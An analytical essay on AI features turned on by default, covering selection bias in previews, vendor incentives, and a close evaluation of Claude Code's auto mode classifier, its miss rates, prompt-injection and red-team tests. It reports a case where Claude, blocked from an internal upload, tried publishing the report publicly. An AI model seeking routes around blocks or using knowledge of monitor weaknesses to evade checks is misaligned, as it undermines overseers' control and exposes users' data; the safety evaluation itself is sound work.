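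The word "agent" can make such a change sound bigger than it is, since an agent that drafts an email may have no more freedom to act than the prompt it replaces. But customers lose the choice to keep using the old method, which will eventually be gone.

Oracle tells administrators which features will arrive switched on. Its *Feature Summary* for an earlier release lists each feature's likely effect on existing work and what a customer must do to enable it. One entry, "Generative AI features enabled by default", needs no action and is rated larger-scale, the rating for features on which Oracle advises customers to focus their testing. Several AI agents in the same release stay off until the customer sets them up.

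### Why preview results may not carry over

Whichever route a vendor takes, its evidence is often subject to a selection effect because it comes from people who chose the preview. They may be more expert, motivated and watchful than other users, so the feature may work better for them. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) notes that people on the newest version of an app may be early adopters or unusually active. Splitting them at random into two groups gives a valid result for people like them, but not necessarily for other users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows that heavy users can also bias short experiments, because a one-week test includes people who open a product every day but probably misses most of those who open it once a month.

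Beta testers can be similar to ordinary users. *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users* (Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues, 2018) compared about 77,000 installations of a beta version of ESET's security software with 499,000 of the standard version. Beta testers were about three years younger on average, were more often IT technicians, and rated their computer skills slightly higher (4.46 against 4.18 on a six-point scale). The two groups had very similar computers, and Stavova and colleagues concluded that the testers represented ordinary users reasonably well, despite large differences in where they lived. However, only about 5% of users answered the questions about age and skill, and the study did not measure how well people used the software.

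In *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020) also measured behaviour, using an electricity pricing experiment in Sacramento, California. The utility randomly invited some households to opt in to a plan that charged more at times of peak demand, and put others on the plan unless they opted out. About 20% of the first group joined, and over 90% of the second group stayed. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, so the researchers could work out how passive households behaved, those that would neither have opted in nor opted out. These households cut their peak use about half as much as the volunteers did.

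In rounded figures, if each volunteer household saves 1 unit, a utility that put 100 households on the plan and kept 90 of them would forecast a total saving of 90 units from the volunteers' results. The actual total would be about 55 units, with 20 from the households that would have volunteered and 35 from the 70 passive ones. The forecast would have been over 60% too high, although the default still saved far more than the opt-in offer's 20 units.

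Fowlie and colleagues found that whether households volunteered had almost no relationship to how much money they stood to save. Inattention explained their choices better than the effort of switching did. So a vendor can't assume that people who skipped a preview had no use for the feature.

None of these studies measured how closely people watch for mistakes, which may matter most for an AI agent. Volunteers probably watch more closely because they know the feature is unfinished. Suppose the agent in the earlier hypothetical product with 10 million users makes a mistake in 10 of every 100,000 actions, whoever is using it. Suppose also that volunteers catch nine in ten mistakes before they do damage, while the users added by the default catch half.

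| Group | Actions per week | Harmful actions per 100,000 | Harmful actions per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 volunteers | 8 million | 1 | 80 |
| 9.3 million users added by the default | 40.5 million | 5 | 2,025 |
| Everyone | 48.5 million | 4.3 | 2,105 |

The rate measured in the preview would have been 1 in 100,000, which implies 485 harmful actions a week after the change. The true number is more than four times as high, although the agent is no worse and the preview rate was accurate for the volunteers.

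The remedy is to test the default on a random sample of people who did not volunteer. In this example, the vendor could randomly choose 1% of the 9.6 million users who had left the feature off, turn it on for them with the notice and off switch it plans to give everyone, and keep another random 1% on the old setting for comparison. About 93,000 of the 96,000 people in the first group would keep the feature, and their agents would take about 405,000 actions a week. At the preview rate, four of those actions would be harmful, but the vendor would find about 20. It should compare everyone it assigned to each group, including those who opted out, because dropping them would reintroduce self-selection.

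A staged rollout can provide this test if its first users are a random sample. Hodgson distinguishes a "canary release" to randomly chosen users from a release to a chosen set, such as staff or beta testers. If a rollout moves from employees to volunteers and then to everyone, the company learns how the default works for people who never chose it only after all of them have it.

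## Why companies switch features on by default

Many software companies judge a feature partly by activation, meaning whether people use it enough to seem likely to stay. Turning a feature on by default can raise an activation metric within days, well before slower harms appear. A company that watches mainly activation will therefore tend to favour turning features on by default, even if everyone reports the results honestly.

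### Experiments that reward use

Amplitude sells software for analysing how people use websites and apps. Its AI agent, Global Agent, answers questions about that data and builds charts. In April, Amplitude announced in *Global Agent chat sidebar opens by default on large screens* (2026) that the agent's sidebar would open automatically on screens at least 1,600 pixels wide. The company filed the change under "Activation" and cited an experiment in which the open sidebar raised the number of users sending messages by 16.6%. It also reported positive signs in how often people saved what they created.

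This default made the agent more visible without letting it do more on its own, but the experiment shows how a company can use a usage metric to choose a default. The 16.6% is a relative increase. If 10 in every 100 users sent messages before, about 12 did afterwards, and the other 88 had an open panel they didn't use. Amplitude doesn't report the starting share, so the number of people affected is unknown.

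At first, the sidebar reopened if a user closed it and then sent fewer than three messages within seven days. Amplitude's *Your AI chat box isn't a strategy. Where you put it is* reports that new users who asked the agent three questions in their first seven days were more likely to keep using the product. The matching thresholds suggest that Amplitude designed the sidebar to get people to the level of use associated with staying. After some users complained about the reopening, Amplitude made the sidebar stay closed once a user closes it, but kept it open by default.

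Amplitude has documented the default's effect on use, but it is less clear whether the extra messages made anyone stay. In *Default prompts are tanking your agent's retention*, Amplitude product manager Jacob Newman writes that sending a second message more than doubles retention. But people who need the product probably send more messages and also stay longer, so persuading others to send messages might not keep them. Amplitude could test this by comparing retention in the two groups of its experiment.

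Amplitude also tested its home page. Fewer than 10% of customers asked a question when the chat box was a small addition to the page. The company then removed almost everything except the chat box and a button for returning to the old page. Use of the agent rose by 55%, and fewer than 3% of users went back. If "use" means the share of people asking questions, it rose to 15.5% at most, so over 80% kept the new page without using the agent.

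Amplitude's explanation is that many users hadn't noticed the agent, and that habit kept them from trying a faster way to work. The results are consistent with this, since some people used the agent once they saw it. The company also rejected a chat box on its chart-building page that performed poorly. Its experiments could provide evidence against a design, but that evidence was mainly how much people used it.

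### Renewals and the price of Copilot

Vendors often sell business software by the seat, or one licence per employee. A customer with many unused seats may buy fewer at renewal, so the vendor has a reason to get more employees using the software before then. This incentive is plausible, but there is only indirect evidence that it has led vendors to change particular defaults. A dispute over consumer subscriptions shows a clearer link between defaults and renewal income.

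In October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Australian Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365. From each subscriber's next renewal, the yearly price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. Subscribers could keep their existing features at the old price, without Copilot, by moving to a "Classic" plan. According to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, subscribers saw that option only after they had begun to cancel.

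The ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, sued Microsoft in October 2025. It alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million subscribers whose plans renewed automatically by presenting only two options, accepting Copilot at the higher price or cancelling. It also alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the Classic plans to get more people onto the more expensive ones. If all 2.7 million had renewed at the new prices, Microsoft would have gained A$108 million to A$135 million a year. The real gain was lower because some people cancelled or found the Classic plan.

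Microsoft has admitted that its two emails and its October blog post did not mention the Classic plans, according to the law firm Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026). It argues that subscribers pay for a product that keeps improving, and that Copilot was part of that improvement. It describes Classic as a temporary offer to people who were leaving, and says it mentioned the plan in a blog post in January 2025. It adds that, apart from currency adjustments, these were the first price rises since it launched the plans in Australia in about 2013 and 2014.

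Maddocks expects the defence to struggle, because Australian courts look at the overall impression a message gives an ordinary consumer. The court had not ruled by July 2026, when the firm published its analysis. Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into the same question in June 2026, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed on 27 July and promised an update by the end of the year (*Microsoft*, 2026). The CMA has made no finding against Microsoft.

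In the Copilot case, the money came from the default subscription plan. From January 2025 subscribers could switch Copilot off, but they had to move to the Classic plan to keep the same features at the old price. A reviewer who looked only at the setting would therefore miss that someone could have the AI off and still be paying for it.

### What Google paid to be the default

Companies seldom publish what a default is worth to them, but the US government's competition case against Google revealed how much Google paid other companies to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) cites the trial court's findings that these payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times Google's other search costs combined. Apple received $20 billion in 2022. Its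 contract gave it 36% of net advertising revenue from the searches it sent to Google, according to trial slides from the Department of Justice (2024).

In 2020, Google also projected that if it lost its default status with Apple, it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on iPhones, worth between $28.2 billion and $32.7 billion in net revenue (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024). In an earlier Google study, researchers secretly changed the search engine on 26 participants' iPhones from Google to Bing, and 12 of them didn't notice.

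Google prepared these estimates for its own decisions, so they are good evidence of what it believed a default was worth. They don't translate directly to AI features, because a search can earn advertising money while an agent's action usually costs money to run. Defaults also have limits, as Google has 80% of searches on Windows computers even though Bing is the default there. The court attributed this partly to Google's quality and reputation.

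Google makes a similar point in its appeal, arguing that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" its search engine because it gave their users the best experience, as MediaPost reports in *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Even if that is true, the default could still be worth billions, because it also brings in people who would have been content with another search engine.

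A default can also improve the product by supplying data. The court found that Google used 13 months of user data to train one part of its ranking system, and that Microsoft would need more than 17 years to collect as much. Better results attract more users, who supply more data. AI memory might keep users because an assistant that has stored someone's preferences is harder to replace. The search case provides no evidence of this, so the incentive to turn memory on early is an inference.

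Companies also compete to provide the assistant that people try first. New Android phones come with a default assistant that opens when the user presses a hardware button, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). The court adds that AI companies want to build a "super assistant" that could help with any task, such as choosing and buying a pair of shoes. A company that leaves its agent off by default may worry that customers will get used to a rival's.

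Phone makers can already sell default positions separately. PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* reports that under a deal Google and Samsung signed in April 2025, Samsung could choose for each device which search entry points to set to Google, and Google paid accordingly. The deal shows that companies put a price on individual defaults, but it does not show that competition has made any AI vendor change a default too early.

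The court's remedies, announced in September 2025, bar Google from exclusive distribution contracts for its Gemini assistant app, according to the Department of Justice. Google may still pay to be the default search engine, as long as its partners can change the default every year and choose different defaults for different browsing modes. It must also share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results for five years.

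The court refused to ban the payments altogether. It accepted that a ban could help competition, but feared that phone and browser makers would lose income and that their customers might suffer. The Department of Justice argues in its brief of 21 October 2026 that the court should first have decided whether its remedies would work without a ban. Google is appealing against both the verdict and the remedies. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the department filed its brief.

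### The cost of keeping two modes

Every independent on/off setting doubles the number of possible configurations, so ten settings produce 1,024. Companies don't test them all, but each mode they keep needs some testing, documentation and support. Microsoft described its Classic plans as a "static offering" that would get no further AI updates and would eventually end. It also stopped offering new subscribers the Personal and Family plans without AI, according to Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes*.

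Companies may have made those decisions to avoid maintaining two products, but the decisions are equally consistent with wanting to sell the more expensive one. Changing a default saves little maintenance by itself, since Anthropic still has to support Manual mode in Claude Code. Vendors save that work when they remove the old mode, as Oracle plans to do with its written prompts. Turning the new mode on by default could make the old one easier to remove by leaving few users on it.

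### Reasons to leave a feature off

AI features cost money whenever they run. Microsoft shareholders sued the company in 2026 over its AI and cloud spending, after costs soared, growth in its Azure cloud business slowed and the share price fell sharply (Udinmwen, 2026, *Microsoft's AI ambitions came with hidden costs*). The lawsuit is evidence that investors care about these costs, but not that the costs have kept any feature off. How the costs affect the choice of default depends on pricing. Each new user of a feature adds cost but no income if customers pay a flat fee, whereas switching the feature on by default can raise revenue if they pay for what they use.

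Legal liability may also restrain companies. In the Australian case, the maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained or, if the court can't determine the benefit, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover for the period. Three times the upper estimate of A$135 million would be A$405 million. But the case concerns what Microsoft told its customers, not damage done by an AI system, so it gives companies a stronger reason to explain a new default properly than to leave the feature off.

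Vendors also seem more careful with large customers. Amplitude gave its open sidebar to its own staff and its Starter and Plus customers a week before Growth and Enterprise customers got it. Anthropic left its Enterprise plan out of the August change to auto mode, and GitHub kept Copilot Memory off for organisations. These companies may have expected administrators to object, or they may have wanted to find faults on smaller accounts first.

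The effect of public complaints is better documented. Complaints led Amplitude to let users close its sidebar permanently, but the company did not go back to the corner icon. They also led Mozilla to add a switch for Firefox's AI features, though only about 1% of users turned everything off. The ACCC says that consumers' reports were critical in alerting it to the Classic plans, and that it also drew on Reddit discussions.

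### How to tell whether incentives bias the decision

A company can profit from a default that is also good for its users, so a profit motive alone doesn't prove bias. The fact that most changes go from off to on doesn't prove it either. Previews usually start switched off, and companies tend to drop the ones that fail, so even a company with nothing to gain would mostly be switching features on.

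Cases where a default raises use but doesn't help users, or harms them, can show whether incentives influence companies' decisions. If incentives had no influence, companies would sometimes switch such a feature off again even when many people used it. They would also judge it by results such as errors and time saved, including the productivity gains that vendors claim for automatic approval, and would describe the alternative as clearly as the new default.

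Amplitude passes part of this test because it stopped reopening the sidebar, even though reopening it had probably produced some extra messages. But its main measure was whether people used the agent, and its results don't show whether they analysed their data faster or more accurately. Microsoft's emails do worse because they left out the cheaper plan, Classic. Microsoft explained that Classic was an offer for departing customers, which is a commercial reason for not telling everyone else.

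To judge how strict a company's standard is for turning features on by default, a reviewer could ask for every feature the company considered making default in the past two years, including those it rejected, with the results for each. If the company approved all of them, the weakest one would show how low its standard was. Counting reversals would not settle the question, because a company can turn a feature off from its own servers without announcing it, and one that rejects bad features during the preview has no default to reverse.

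The reviewer should also ask what result would have kept the feature off, and whether the company wrote that down before the test. Suppose an open sidebar brings in 16.6% more people but leaves the quality and speed of their work unchanged. Two teams could run this experiment and report it accurately but make different decisions, because a team with a target for messages would keep the sidebar open and a team with a target for better work would have no reason to.

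## Measuring whether automatic approval is safer than asking the user

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it published safety results as well as usage figures. It had spent several months testing whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts. The tests measured harm rather than activity, and auto mode could have failed them. Auto mode did better than the average user by a wide margin, but the results don't show how many more dangerous actions Claude attempts when nobody approves its steps.

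### From preview to default

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as a reason for the feature. In March, Anthropic described the old default, a prompt before every file change and command, as deliberately conservative. It recommended using the auto mode preview in isolated environments, where a mistake can't affect anything valuable, because auto mode's check might let some risky actions through.

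Anthropic made auto mode available to more users before changing the default. It came to the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). From June, customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud could also opt in (Anthropic, 2026).

On August 14, auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic did not repeat the advice about isolated environments in its announcement, but recommended that users still review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. Volunteers in the preview had therefore received stricter advice than users switched to auto mode by default, who might be working on any computer.

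Anthropic then extended the default in several steps, which Anthropic lists in the program's release notes:

| Date in 2026 | Change to sessions with no saved setting |
|---|---|
| September 25 | Interactive sessions start in auto mode on outside cloud providers, or with usage reporting off |
| September 28 | Interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan and provider |
| September 29 | Automated runs on outside providers, or with usage reporting off, also start in auto mode |
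| October 16 | Those automated runs go back to Manual mode |

The release notes give no reason for the October reversal. Nobody is there to approve actions during an automated run, so in Manual mode Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has approved it in advance. In auto mode, the same action goes ahead if the checking model approves it. The default therefore determines whether the action happens as well as who checks it.

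On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. These apps include Cowork, an agent that works with people's files and online services. *Cowork and chat become one Claude* (Vonk, 2026) lists Manual as the default when Anthropic merged Cowork with its chatbot in September. Anthropic says that its published data are specific to Claude Code, though it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products. Those data can't show how well the check protects an office worker who lets Claude handle documents and email.

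### Where Enterprise and API customers stand

Whether an Enterprise customer starts in auto mode now depends on the product. The table lists the built-in defaults in late November 2026. API customers are developers who pay for Claude based on how much they use.

| | Pro, Max and Team | Enterprise | API and outside clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive | Auto | Auto, or Manual with the HIPAA configuration | Auto |
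| Claude Code, automated runs | Manual | Manual | Manual |
| Cowork | Auto, with the change still reaching Team | Manual, except in the Chrome side panel | Does not apply |

Anthropic made the change for Enterprise and API customers in version 2.1.283, so programmers whose company keeps them on an older version may still get Manual mode.

Enterprise administrators have a Cowork setting that lets new tasks start in automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, this setting is on by default, although for now it affects only the side panel in the Chrome browser. An administrator who wants to keep manual approval can turn it off before Anthropic extends the default.

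### How the classifier decides

The checking model is a classifier, which sorts proposed actions into "allow" or "block". Before the classifier runs, Claude Code applies any fixed rules the user or administrator has written, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Most file reading and most edits inside the user's working folder then go ahead without a check. The classifier checks nearly everything else, mainly commands and network activity.

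The classifier bases its decision on the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the actions Claude has taken. Claude Code normally removes the results of those actions, such as the text of a web page, so that hostile text in them can't reach the classifier directly. Separate software scans incoming material for hostile text.

Anthropic writes the classifier's rules in ordinary language and ranks them in four tiers:

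1. The classifier always blocks some actions, such as sending private data to an outside party, even if the user asks for them.
2. It blocks other destructive or risky actions unless something clears them.
3. Listed exceptions clear routine cases.
4. A specific request from the user can clear the rest.

A user's request authorises an action only if it describes that action. Asking Claude to clean up a project doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history unless the user specifically asks for that. By default, the classifier treats every location as external except the working folder and the online copies of the project already linked to it, so it may block an upload to a company's own storage until someone lists that storage as trusted.

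Users can set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so it can lose a limit when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule when a limit must be guaranteed.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for another way. In an example from Anthropic's own staff, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public site instead. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Repeated blocks also bring back the permission prompts, and auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

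### The planted command

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone can't show whether they review requests carefully, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% if only 3% of requests deserved refusal. Anthropic contrasts it with how often users reject Claude's plans for whole tasks, which is 39% of the time. The higher rejection rate shows that users are willing to refuse. But it doesn't show how carefully they review permission prompts, because people may reject a plan when they would rather do the work differently, which is seldom a reason to refuse a single command.

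A test of whether people pay attention to permission prompts has to include a request that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands.

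The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
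| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both approvals would still have let 110 through.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably not harder to recognise. The decline among testers is consistent with approval fatigue, although some of it may have occurred because those who reached 50 prompts were quicker to click from the start.

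Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared, since the project wasn't theirs. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could also have made them more careful than usual. A programmer responsible for a live database might refuse far more than 17%, and the experiment can't show how many more.

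### The classifier's own mistakes

Anthropic had published earlier tests of the classifier in March. According to a summary by the blog gu-log (2026), the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented cases of data leaking out. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls.

The 52 real cases are the most relevant to ordinary use, but their 17% miss rate is based on only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since then.

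The same tests show that the miss rate partly reflects Anthropic's choice to accept more misses in exchange for far fewer wrongful blocks. The first stage of its two-stage classifier, used alone, wrongly blocked 8.5% of real tool calls and missed 6.6% of the real overreaching actions. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A vendor can change that balance in an update without changing the default setting, so a reviewer should ask for both rates each time the classifier changes.

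*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) draws on interviews with staff at companies that use auto mode. At Gusto, which makes payroll software, about 10% of sessions included a block by auto mode, and Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 independent tool calls has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. False alarms alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure, although one of its engineers found that the blocks he saw made sense.

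### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still opt-in. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting records from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

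Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action scoring 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 sessions in each mode contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the percentages would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

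Users also chose their mode, and some switch to manual review for dangerous work. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on production systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because the work is riskier, even if manual review is no worse at preventing them. There may also be an opposite bias, since auto mode sessions probably contain more actions and so more chances to go wrong. The comparison supports Anthropic's conclusion but is much weaker evidence than the experiment, where the classifier and the testers judged the same commands.

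### Tests by outside companies

Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that succeeded, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

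Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to take control of an agent by putting instructions in material it reads. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times against every model, both with an automatic reviewer and with permission checks off. It used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for comparison.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | With an automatic reviewer | With permission checks off |
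|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, three models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Most of Claude's protection evidently came from the models themselves. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successful attacks out of 2,160, so there were almost none left for auto mode to prevent. The Codex results are better evidence that automatic review can help, since successful attacks fell from 137 to 42.

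A result of zero successes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% if repeated runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, since the test then resembles 72 independent trials more than 720. The ranking of the two products is even less certain, because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both, which left out safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Anthropic does not report how well people would have done against either company's attacks.

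### What Anthropic left out of the comparison

Anthropic commissioned the main experiment and sells the product, so it has a reason to present the results favourably. Its published account doesn't include the number of different commands the testers saw. If the 1,053 prompts came from a few dozen commands, the 89% figure would be a less reliable guide to new commands. An independent group could repeat the study, preferably with programmers working on their own projects.

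The experiment also covers only part of what the default changes. Most edits inside the working folder skip the classifier, so the new default removes the user's approval of these edits without adding another check. Users can often undo a bad edit and read all the changes later. But someone who no longer sees each edit could miss an error in how a program calculates wages, and a study of dangerous commands would not detect that kind of error.

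The largest omission is any alternative other than routine prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for AI agents. Two of them ask less often by applying a user's answer to later requests as a standing rule. Twelve enforce permissions without relying on an AI's judgement, either through fixed software checks or by asking the user. None combines little effort for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement without AI, so these alternatives have weaknesses of their own.

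Another alternative is a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, no matter what it tries to do. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox can also run alongside auto mode. The study shows that auto mode is safer than inattentive approval of routine prompts, but it had no sandbox group and no group with fewer prompts, so it does not show that auto mode is the safest default Anthropic could have chosen.

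### How much more could go wrong before the advantage disappears

The experiment holds the number of dangerous commands equal for people and the classifier. In real use, that number can change when the default does:

**dangerous actions let through = dangerous attempts × share missed**

Of the same 1,053 dangerous actions attempted, people let through 910 and the classifier let through 116. If Claude attempts three times as many dangerous actions in auto mode, the classifier lets through 348, still far fewer than 910. If Claude attempts more than 7.8 times as many (910 ÷ 116), auto mode lets through more than people did, even though the classifier still catches 89% of them.

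Attempts could rise if people give an agent more work when it no longer interrupts them, run several sessions at once, or take longer to notice that it has misunderstood the task. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four auto mode sessions open and has left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

The break-even point depends heavily on how carefully the user was reading before. The table also shows what happens if the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, as it did with the real cases in March. The last three rows are hypothetical users.

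| Share of dangerous commands the user refuses | Break-even if the classifier misses 11% | Break-even if it misses 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 or more prompts) | 8.6 times | 5.5 times |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 7.8 times | 5.0 times |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 7.5 times | 4.8 times |
| 50% | 4.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 80% | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | Already worse | Already worse |

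Auto mode is very likely safer for someone who approves nearly everything, but for someone who catches 80% of dangerous commands, it would be less safe if dangerous attempts doubled. The calculation also counts every command equally, so the break-even point is lower if the classifier's misses tend to be more destructive than the commands people approve by mistake.

### Why "9 times longer" does not settle it

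Vorwerck writes that, across all Claude Code use, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This figure and the 7.8 figure measure different things, so the fact that nine is higher does not show that the advantage has gone.

Suppose a task takes Claude 90 minutes and 40 commands, and Manual mode stops it for approval every 10 minutes. In auto mode, Claude runs the same 40 commands without stopping. The time between interruptions rises from 10 minutes to 90, but the number of dangerous attempts stays the same. Conversely, a user who opens four sessions instead of one might produce four times as many dangerous attempts with no change in the time between interruptions in each session.

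The amount of work people do is a better guide. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more proposed code changes, which is far less than a 7.8-fold increase. But the number of finished changes is weak evidence of how many commands Claude tried while making them.

Anthropic could measure the rise in attempts directly by keeping a random group of users in Manual mode. The classifier would run silently for that group, without blocking anything, and run as usual for everyone else. Comparing weekly flagged actions per user between the two groups would show how much attempts had risen, provided Anthropic also checked a sample of the flags for false alarms.

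### What Codex and GitHub Copilot do by default

Other coding agents use similar technology with different defaults. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, as of May 2026 Codex starts by default in a sandbox where it can read files, edit the project and run routine commands without asking. It asks the user when it needs to go further, for example to use the network. Users can opt in to sending those requests to an automatic reviewer instead. Hall, an editor at the technology site 9to5Mac, notes that OpenAI at one point excluded its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 from automatic approval as a precaution.

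GitHub made assisted permissions generally available for its Copilot coding agent on October 26. When Copilot requests permission to run a command, access a file location or open a web address, a model classifies the request. If the model classes it as clearly safe, Copilot proceeds. Otherwise, the user decides. Users choose whether to turn this mode on, though a company's administrators can make it the default for new sessions (GitHub, 2026). If the administrators' chosen default isn't available, the session starts with manual approval.

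| Agent and mode | What runs without a prompt | Who decides about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (the default) | Most reading, most edits in the working folder, and whatever the classifier passes | The classifier, with the user stepping in after repeated blocks |
| Codex, default settings | Reading, project edits and routine commands inside the sandbox | The user |
| GitHub Copilot, assisted permissions (opt-in) | Requests that a model classes as clearly safe | The user |

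GitHub's design leaves doubtful requests to a person, which helps only if that person reads them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If a product with an equally accurate classifier had sent those 937 to the same testers and let through the 116 it missed, 916 dangerous commands would have run, slightly more than the 910 with a prompt for every command.

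People may well read a rare prompt more carefully than their fiftieth of the day. For prompting only on flagged commands to be safer than prompting on every command, users would have to refuse more than 15% of the flagged commands. They would have to refuse all of them to match the safety of auto mode.

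## When a cautious default does more harm than good

If frequent prompts lead people to switch off every check, a default that lets some actions run without approval could be safer for them than the seemingly more cautious one that requires approval every time. Opponents of conservative defaults also argue that these settings hold back useful work, leave protective features to experts, and make users responsible for decisions they can't judge.

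### Workarounds

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can delete files or send data. 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

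Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, about 48% of users had rules that made most prompts for shell commands pointless. Otherwise, about 24% did. Either way, many people got little protection from the cautious default.

The users who write these rules probably benefit most from auto mode, because it sets aside rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code and sends the commands they covered to the classifier. Sessions that start with checks bypassed are weaker evidence for the new default, because the default doesn't change them.

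*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the script run any code it contains. These reports can't show how often automatic approval goes well.

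The best counterargument is that workarounds are a reason to improve the prompts or add a sandbox, not necessarily to give the agent more autonomy. Microsoft faced the same problem with Windows Vista, which asked for approval before system-level changes. Fathi reports in *User Account Control* that people using administrator accounts at home approved 89% of prompts, and that some expert users turned them off. In a lab study, 13% of participants could explain in detail why they were seeing a prompt, compared with 83% for new designs. Windows 7 then merged some prompts, according to Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control*.

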